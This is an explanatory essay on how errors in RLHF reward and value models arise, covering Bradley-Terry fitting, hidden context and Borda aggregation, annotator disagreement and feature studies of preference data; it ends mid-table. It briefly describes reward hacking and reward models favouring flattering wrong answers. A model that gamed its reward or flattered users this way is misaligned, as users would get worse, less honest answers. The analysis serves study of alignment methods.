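# What the errors of learned reward models say about human preferences, and how they shape the policies trained on them

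## Reward models, value models and their three kinds of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and Meta did the same with Llama 2.

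Reward models learn from comparisons between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

Three different things are called "error". The reward model sometimes wrongly predicts what an annotator will choose. Many versions of the method also use a value model, which predicts partway through an answer how well the finished answer will score, and this prediction can also be wrong. The third error is the gap between an answer's score and its actual worth to people. Each is measured against a different standard, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

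### How the training works

Before it is trained on comparisons, a language model learns to predict text and then to imitate answers that people wrote, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers go on to use comparisons because written demonstrations are expensive and a quality like tone or harmlessness has no single correct answer to imitate, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book).

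One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and a reward model has to learn from that preference. The annotator may have wanted the right name, liked the caution, or simply preferred a full sentence to two words, but the label would be the same in each case.

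Preference data lacks detail in other ways. Lambert stresses that a chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced this to a win or loss for training. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2's reward model, but Lambert reports that the company dropped the strength ratings from training for Llama 3 because the gains were shrinking.

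To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add a small one that outputs a single number for a given prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and p is the probability that the annotator picks the first one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, p is 0.5.

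Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.8, so p is 0.69. If the annotator picks the first answer, the label is 1 and the prediction was 0.31 too low. If the annotator picks the second, the label is 0 and the prediction was 0.69 too high. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choice more probable, and the push on the scores is proportional to this error. The loss it minimises is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed choice, which is 0.37 in the first case and 1.17 in the second.

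Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also have given 0.69. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. Liu and colleagues doubt this for real datasets, where annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and they warn that ignoring this variation can bias the scores.

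Now the language model itself goes back into training. In this stage it has the name "policy", which means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With an imperfect reward model, this can end in reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality that people care about falls. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The policy's training maximises the average of

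r(x, y) − τ · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. The number τ sets how much drifting costs. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the usual name, KL penalty. Take an answer that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference model would. The logarithm of ten is 2.3, so at τ = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 of its score.

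Liu and colleagues also give the best policy under this objective. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. At τ = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of score multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by about 2.7. So the penalty slows the drift, but it doesn't distinguish deserved scores from undeserved ones. Lambert notes that many projects that train models to reason, using automatic checks on the answers, switch the penalty off entirely.

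The advantage is how much better an answer, or a single token of it (a word or piece of a word), scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer or token, and a negative one lowers it. The raw score isn't enough to decide whether an answer should become more or less likely, because a score of 0.9 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.5 but poor on one where it usually gets 1.5.

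Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the dominant algorithm in early systems, trains a value model to supply this expectation. The value model is another copy of the language model, and at every token it predicts the reward that the finished answer will get, usually minus the KL penalty. PPO also caps the size of each update so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy too much.

Two newer algorithms, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have no value model. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their scores. If four answers score 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three, 0.67, from the best answer's score and gives every token in that answer the resulting advantage of 0.53. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.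 Both algorithms save the memory a value model would use, but lose its token-by-token predictions.

### The three errors

The *preference residual* is the human label minus the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. In the example above, with a label of 1 for picking the first answer and 0 for passing it over, the residual is +0.31 or −0.69. Anyone who has the comparison and the reward model can compute it. It corrects the reward model and goes no further: the policy's updates use scores, and the residuals never reach them. (This holds for RLHF with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that fits the policy straight to the comparisons, lets the same kind of miss move the policy itself.)

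The *reward error* is the reward model's score minus the ground-truth reward, which is the score the same answer would get if the scoring measured exactly what people value. No developer can compute this error for a real system, because the true reward is, as Liu and colleagues put it, "not directly observed" and has to be inferred from comparisons. Experimenters instead use a stand-in for the true reward, usually another model. Outside such experiments, developers can't subtract the reward error from the score, so the policy is trained on a score that includes it. If an answer worth 0.5 gets a score of 1.2, the policy's training uses 1.2, with no indication that 0.7 of it is error.

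An error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount is harmless, because it changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Errors that favour one answer over another do cause trouble, and they can occur even when the residual is low. Lambert lists several biases in preference data, including preferences for long answers and for answers that flatter or agree with the user. Say a flattering but wrong answer scores 1.2, a correct one scores 0.4, and the annotator picks the flattering one. The residual is +0.31, the smaller in size of the two possible residuals, and the correction raises the flattering answer's score a little more. The reward model did fairly well on this pair as measured by the residual, but it ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and the correction makes its reward error slightly worse.

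There may also be no ground-truth reward. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) set out the assumptions that RLHF has inherited, starting with the assumptions that human preferences exist and that people can measure all of them. They point to behavioural economists who reject even the first. They deliberately use the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying that the model represents human values accurately. Reward error is still a useful concept, but any figure for it depends on whose judgement is treated as the truth.

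The value model's *temporal-difference error* is the change in its prediction from one step to the next, plus any reward received at that step. If we ignore the KL penalty and the prediction is 0.5 before a certain token and 0.8 after it, the error for that token is +0.3. If the answer then ends and the reward model gives it 1.2, the error at the final step is +0.4. For most of the answer, then, the value model's prediction is compared only with its own next prediction. At the final step, it is compared with the reward model's score rather than a human label.

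The training program can compute this temporal-difference error at every token and uses it both to correct the value model and to calculate the advantage. In PPO's usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, a token's advantage includes the errors at later tokens, with less weight on those further away. The temporal-difference error therefore affects the policy directly. But the value model learns to predict the reward model's score, including its mistakes. If the reward model overrates flattery by 0.7, a well-trained value model comes to expect the extra 0.7, and the temporal-difference errors then don't reveal the mistake.

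Lambert and colleagues complain that the literature uses "value" both for these numerical predictions and for moral or ethical principles. In "value model", the word refers only to the numerical predictions.

### Two senses of "content"

Asking what an error reveals about a preference means asking about its content, and philosophers use that word in two ways.

The *informational content* of a signal is whatever someone could infer from it. From a residual of −0.69, an observer can infer that the annotator passed over an answer to which the reward model had given a 69 per cent chance of being preferred. An observer who also has both texts can start to guess why. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a very strict version of this idea. As a page at Minds Online summarises it, a state R carries information about another state S if, given certain background conditions, R makes S certain. Hardly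 anything in nature meets that standard, and no residual will. For reward models, a looser standard is enough, under which a signal has informational content if it changes the probability of another state.

*Representational content* is what a signal represents, so that the signal can be right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* treats a representation as an object with semantic properties, such as truth-conditions and a truth-value. A weather report that it rained is false if it didn't rain, whoever reads it. A wet pavement also carries information about rain, but it can't be false. If someone wet it with a hose, a passer-by who concludes that it rained has made the mistake.

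The preference residual clearly has informational content, but it is harder to tell whether it represents anything. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that reward prediction errors, the brain's counterpart of the temporal-difference error, do represent something. From here on, "content" means informational content unless qualified as "representational content".

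## What one prediction error says about a preference

A preference residual is a single number, but an annotator can have many reasons for a choice. How much an observer can infer from it about those reasons depends on how the residual enters the reward model's training.

### From a residual to a correction

Let c be the human label (1 or 0) and d the score difference r₁ − r₂, so that the predicted probability p is σ(d). The loss on one comparison is

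L = −c · log p − (1 − c) · log(1 − p)

When d changes slightly, p changes by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss in p, which is −c/p + (1 − c)/(1 − p), leaves

dL/dd = p − c

Training lowers the loss, so it moves d the opposite way, in proportion to c − p. That is the preference residual.

Now suppose that the score is linear in its features: r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures some property of the answer and each w is a weight. Write Δfⱼ for the first answer's value on feature j minus the second's. Then d is the sum of all the wⱼΔfⱼ, and one step of training changes each weight by

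change in wⱼ = η · (c − p) · Δfⱼ

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The residual gives the correction its sign and size, and the feature differences give its direction. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs.

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A correct answer of 300 words scores 1.2 and a wrong one of 400 words scores 0.4, so p is again 0.69. If the annotator picks the wrong answer, the residual is −0.69. The feature differences are +1 for accuracy and −1 for length, so at η = 0.1 the accuracy weight falls by 0.069 and the length weight rises by 0.069.

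Whatever the annotator's reason, the update is the same, because it spreads the correction over every feature on which the two answers differ. Only further comparisons, in which accuracy and length come apart, can separate the two weights. (An estimator with a separate error for each feature could correct one and leave the other, but it would need separate labels.)

The features of a real reward model are unnamed numbers. A model built on LLaMA 7B feeds 4,096 of them to its final layer for each prompt and answer, and training also changes the layers that compute them. The rule still holds if we replace the features with the gradients of the two scores.

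### Only differences within a prompt

After the update above, the first answer scores 1.34 and the second 0.68. Both scores rose, even though the first answer had just lost the comparison, because the update increased the weight on length and both answers have some length. The gap between the scores shrank from 0.8 to 0.66.

Comparisons determine only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so any amount that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of r₁ − r₂. A reward model could score every answer to a medical question five points above every answer to a legal one without contradicting any comparison.

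The same cancellation removes any feature that has the same value for both answers, such as the topic of the prompt or the annotator's age. The difference is zero, so training never changes the feature's weight. Age can matter only in combination with a feature that differs between the answers, for instance if older annotators prefer longer answers. Two features that always differ together cause a similar problem. If the more accurate answer is 100 words longer in every pair, the data determine the combined effect of accuracy and length but not how much each contributes.

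### What remains at the best fit

At the lowest point of the total loss, no small change to any weight helps. The corrections from all the comparisons therefore cancel, for every feature j that the model uses:

Σ (c − p) · Δfⱼ = 0

The residuals are then uncorrelated with every feature difference in the model. (Which answer comes first in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them flips the sign of both the residual and the difference. Counting each pair in both orders makes both averages zero, and the sum above is then exactly what a correlation measures.)

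So if the reward model has length as a feature, a plot of its training residuals against length differences will show no linear trend, however much people care about length. A trend can appear only for something the model leaves out. That could be a missing feature, a curve (if people like longer answers up to 500 words and dislike them beyond that), or a combination (if length helps in essays and hurts in factual answers). Researchers have looked for missing features in real preference data, but a feature may correlate with the residuals only because it correlates with another feature that drives the choices.

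A reward model can be incomplete even if its residuals show no pattern. Suppose the model omits accuracy, and the accurate answer is usually the longer one. Fitting the model then increases the weight on length to account for both. The omission affects the residuals noticeably only in pairs where the shorter answer is the accurate one, and there may be few of those.

The result also has limits. Developers often add a regularisation penalty, (λ/2) · Σwⱼ², to keep the weights small. The sum above then equals λwⱼ instead of zero, so the residuals keep a slight correlation with features the model already uses. In a deep network, the condition still applies to the final layer once the fit is complete, but developers may stop training before then. A large network may also memorise its training labels, which shrinks the residuals towards zero without teaching the network anything general about preferences.

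The zero correlation between prediction errors and length holds only for the comparisons used in the fit. If the errors correlate with length on new comparisons, the weight on length may reflect chance patterns in the first sample, or the new annotators may have different tastes.

### Seventy against thirty

Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and 70 pick A. The best fit gives A a probability of p = 0.7 of being picked, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. The residual is +0.3 for each of the 70 annotators who picked A and −0.7 for each of the 30 who picked B, so the two groups' totals, +21 and −21, cancel. Adding annotators won't remove these residuals if they split the same way. A bigger network won't either, because it gets the same prompt and the same two answers every time.

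A 70/30 split between answers A and B can have very different causes. Each annotator may waver, picking A seven times in ten. Alternatively, 70 out of 100 annotators may always pick A while the other 30 always pick B. Something the reward model isn't given, such as which answer came first on the screen, may determine each choice. Some annotators may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

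Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe a comparison by three quantities: the average lean towards one answer, the persistent disagreement (the variance between annotators in their own leanings), and the share of responses that express no strict preference. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the first. In the 70/30 case, the average lean is 0.4, but the persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and the share without a preference anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent, though a high value of one limits the other. If two cases have the same average lean, no test that uses only anonymous choices can tell them apart with a worst-case error rate below one half.

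Other kinds of data can do this. The table shows what would happen if the annotators saw the same pair twice or could decline to choose.

| How the 70/30 split arises | Same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Share picking "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, picking A 70% of the time | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% pick at random | 30% | 60% |
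| Everyone picks the answer shown first, which is A 70% of the time | 42%, if the order is drawn afresh | 0% |

Two different annotators disagree 42 per cent of the time in every row. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between this figure and the same-annotator figure is always half the persistent disagreement. Repeat labels from the same annotator can't distinguish the first row from the last, but recording the screen order and giving it to the reward model as a feature can, because the residuals in the last row then disappear.

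The task in the simulations was to decide for each comparison whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the system or ask people further questions. With only 512 anonymous labels per comparison, the decisions stayed near chance. They became reliable when the data also included abstentions and repeated answers from the same person. There were no trials with human annotators, and the proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's leanings. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would look like a group with stable preferences.

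Knowing which annotator made each choice also helps, because it links one person's choices across comparisons. Without that information, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the difference in reward between two answers varies across annotators. An M-estimator is any method that chooses its estimate by minimising an average loss over the data. Standard reward model training is one, so replacing its loss with another average loss won't solve the problem.

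Mistakes can also produce the 0.7, if all hundred annotators prefer A but 30 click the wrong button. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, simulated such mistakes by flipping 30 per cent of the labels in four public datasets and training reward models of several sizes on each. The models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The random mistakes mostly shrank the gaps between scores without reversing them.

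Real disagreement also shrinks the difference between two answers' scores. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a Bradley-Terry model has no other way to represent a split vote. A small difference may therefore mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that people have strong but opposing preferences.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

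Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat all these cases as "hidden context", their name for anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In their formal model, an answer a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility. All the randomness comes from z, which can include who the annotator is, which instructions she received, the day of the week or a momentary slip of judgement. The reward model learns only from choice frequencies averaged over z.

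An annotator's beliefs about the system in training can also be hidden context. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long, safe one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the short road, and someone who doubts it may prefer the long one, even if both want the same thing. In the paper's human study, priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences.

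Standard training has to turn all this into one score per answer. If each answer's score can be adjusted freely, the zero-sum condition from the best fit applies to each answer separately. The residuals over all of an answer's comparisons add up to zero, so its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Since predicted wins rise with the score, answers that win more often get higher scores. This is the ranking a Borda count would give, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above the other candidates.

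The theorem assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Regularisation doesn't change the ranking. Real datasets cover few of the possible answers to a prompt, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Their votes lower the ranking of this information, which benefits them slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. Averaging users' utilities instead would have kept the information in the chatbot's answers.

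Majorities needn't be at fault, as another of their examples shows:

- Answer A is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest.
- Answer B is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the rest.
- Answer C is worth 2 to everyone.

The average utilities of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer them in the same order: 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 90 per cent prefer B to C. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. B comes first because it beats C so often, and a policy trained on these scores would favour B over A, even though A's average utility is more than twice as high.

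Here the residuals do show the misfit. The best-fitting scores predict that A beats B with probability 0.46, but the actual probability is 0.60. For A over C they predict 0.74 against an actual 0.60, and for B over C they predict 0.76 against 0.90. The average residuals on the three pairs are therefore +0.14, −0.14 and +0.14. They cancel for each answer, as they must, but an analyst who checked each pair would see that one score per answer cannot reproduce these choices.

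In other cases, the comparisons don't reveal which answer is better on average. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the other half. B's average is 1, so B is better. If B is instead worth 1 to half of people and −3 to the other half, its average is −1, so A is better. People split 50/50 between A and B in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

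If hidden context adds random noise to the utility of every answer, drawn independently from the same distribution, then the Borda order and the average-utility order agree (under mild conditions on the noise). The two orders can differ when people's opinions vary more about some answers than about others. The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of other answers it beats for that person, so it plays down extreme likes and dislikes. This does harm in the Pell Grant case, but the paper adds that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Borda voting also rewards tactical voting, so an annotator could misreport her preferences to move the scores in her favor.

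The impossibility proof depends on the assumption that z fully determines a person's choice, so someone who mildly prefers B and someone who badly needs it both pick B every time. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume instead that each person's choices vary according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and vary more when two options are close. Under that assumption, one person's repeated choices on the same task measure the strength of the preference. Someone who picks B ten times out of ten probably cares more than someone who picks it six times.

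One comparison per user is still not enough, however many users take part. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between the options being ranked, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities within fixed bounds and averages them, needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving Δ quadruples the number. Even a few repeats per user may be hard to get. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The approach also assumes that everyone wavers at the same known rate for a given difference in utility, so an indecisive person would look indifferent.

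### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that the average may be out of reach and try to detect the hidden context instead. In their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a spread s, and gives the first answer a probability of winning of

p = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

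where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture how much an answer's utility varies with the hidden context, so it needn't shrink as data accumulate.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit something harmful, so a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

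The test set was 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher.

| Reward model | Trained on | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
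| Standard | Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. Both DPL models did worse than the standard one until the researchers scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, which is close to the worst case. A harmful but useful answer gets a high mean and a wide spread because the two objectives give it conflicting labels, so its first percentile is low. The researchers measured only which answer the reward models scored higher and didn't train a policy on the scores.

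Hidden context across a whole dataset can be measured with r², the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread. A low r² should indicate a lot of hidden context. The mean-and-spread version gave an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

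Comparisons alone can't determine the value of r², because adding a constant to the mean scores of all answers to one prompt changes no predicted choice but can raise r² by spreading the means across prompts. The drop on mixed data is still good evidence, since it appeared in both versions and the researchers had added the hidden context themselves.

The spread has a similar problem. For p to be 0.7, the means must be about 0.52 apart if the combined spread is 1, or 5.2 apart if it is 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so we cannot tell from comparisons how contested an answer is in absolute terms.

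Their solution adds two coarse labels to each answer: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at scores of 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of clearing the low bar and a 50 per cent chance of clearing the high one, its mean score is 1 and its spread is 1. If the chances are 69 and 50 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. However, the extra labels came from other reward models and language model judges, so the measured spread depends partly on those models' standards.

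Even a correct spread would not separate the rows of the 70/30 table, because wavering, opposed camps and on-screen order are all hidden context that widens the distribution.

### Telling noise from disagreement

Most methods for separating noise from disagreement assume where the randomness comes from. *RewardUQ* (2026) states the usual assumption, that the reward is a fixed number and all the irreducible randomness is in the label. The 30 who picked B then count as noise by definition. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), annotators share one true reward but differ in how reliably they choose the higher-reward answer, and some may tend to choose the lower-reward one. Under that model, the 30 could be careless, inexpert or hostile, but they could not have a different preference.

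*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out contradictory labels as errors but keeps differences of degree, as when one annotator rates a pair "good" and "normal" and another rates it "good" and "bad". The Bayesian model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) instead uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the truth better than traditional ways of combining labels, but its success depends on the recorded backgrounds being the ones that matter.

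Some evidence suggests that disagreement between raters reflects more than each person's inconsistency. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted score distributions with repeated human ratings. The ratings often form clusters or fall at opposite extremes instead of scattering slightly around one value, and the model's predicted distributions have several peaks more often where raters disagree more. This pattern fits groups with opposing opinions better than a shared opinion with small random variation. But the evidence is indirect, because the clustered ratings come from different people, and each person might have rated differently on another day.

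Some labels don't express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes labels that express stable preferences, labels that express weak preferences partly created by the question, and labels given without any preference. The last kind corresponds to the random pickers in the 70/30 table, and averaging any number of their answers gives no information about what they want.

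*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from a small share to nearly 50 per cent, with more expected on complex or ambiguous prompts. If disagreement is concentrated on ambiguous prompts, some of the apparent noise may come from people interpreting the prompts differently.

The HH-RLHF dataset shows how hard it is in practice to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset's original labels. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average still scored the rejected answer higher. The researchers interpreted these labels as wrong, and GPT-4 mostly agreed with the models. In a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label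 on 95.6 per cent of the pairs where the models most strongly favoured the chosen answer, but on only 16.4 per cent of those where they most strongly favoured the rejected one.

Some of these labels are surely mistakes. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator prefers "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. That reply is hard to defend as either more helpful or more harmless. The models' average score difference was −5.86, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.003 and a residual of almost 1.

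The agreement with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share a majority taste that some annotators don't. The mixture of objectives probably explains only some of the errors, since Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models could infer the objective from the original prompts. Wang and colleagues propose flipping or softening the suspect labels, which is probably right for the question about studying. But if a consistent minority of annotators produced some of the other suspect labels, flipping or softening those labels removes that minority's preferences from the training data.

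## Which features turn up in the errors of real reward models

A reward model that gives high scores to long answers may be predicting its annotators' preferences correctly, even if its developers wish those preferences were different. If it gives length more weight than the annotators do, it has made an error. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure both how much a feature matters to the annotators and how much it affects the model's scores, but many studies measure only one.

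### What annotators choose

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features that predict annotators' choices without listing candidates in advance. They turn the two answers in each comparison into vectors, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network learns to rebuild its input from a list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to match something a person can recognise, such as emoji or a refusal.

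Each dataset got 32 features, and about four were active on a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature from five pairs in which that feature was strong. A smaller model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those labels correlated significantly with the feature's actual values.

The last step is a logistic regression on the human label c, run separately for each feature:

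Pr(c = 1) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted. The table gives some results as changes in the predicted win rate when an answer has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
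| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The other two datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. Some preferences conflict. For example, LMArena's users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a chatbot that refuses unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, which makes the source of each label hidden context.

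The features predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

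These are still correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, and the sustainability result shows how misleading a correlation can be. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the annotators were probably marking responses down for digressing. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it.

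The refusal result is different because the annotators really did prefer responses that the developers didn't want. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. The model scored 8.9 per cent, whereas guessing would score 25 per cent. They then flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, and performance on the other questions didn't change significantly.

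The first model had learned what LMArena's voters preferred, and the second was deliberately trained, with flipped labels, to predict their preferences wrongly. The intervention introduced errors as measured by the preference residual on the original votes, and it counts as an improvement only by the developers' standard for a good answer.

Annotators also differ in their preferences. Most in the Community Alignment dataset prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature, learned from up to 16 conversations, improved predictions slightly but significantly.

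### Where scores and labels disagree

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward model's scores. It compares two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. One model was trained on three other datasets and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF, so the comparison shows what HH-RLHF added.

GPT-4 Turbo first labelled every answer for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to teach. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

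The *feature imprint* measures how much the reward model rewards each feature. It comes from a regression of the scores on the feature labels:

r = αᵢ + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + ε

Each t is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, each β is that feature's imprint, and ε is what the features don't explain. The constant αᵢ accounts for everything the two answers in pair i share, including the prompt.

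The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an imprint of 2.09 gives the harmless answer an 89 per cent chance of winning if nothing else differs. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which still gives the more eloquent answer a 69 per cent chance. We can't tell from this whether 0.81 is too high, because an imprint describes only the model, and annotators may like eloquence just as much.

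*Alignment resistance* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that human labellers rejected, or equivalently the share with a residual above 0.5 in absolute value. It fell from 43 per cent in the first model to 26 per cent in the second. The second figure is close to the quarter of HH-RLHF's training pairs that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models got wrong.

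The next table splits the pairs by whether each model matched the human label. The last column shows how often GPT-4's feature labels favoured the same answer as the annotator.

| First model | Second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 sides with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 48% | 86% |
| Miss | Match | 26% | 74% |
| Match | Miss | 8% | 47% |
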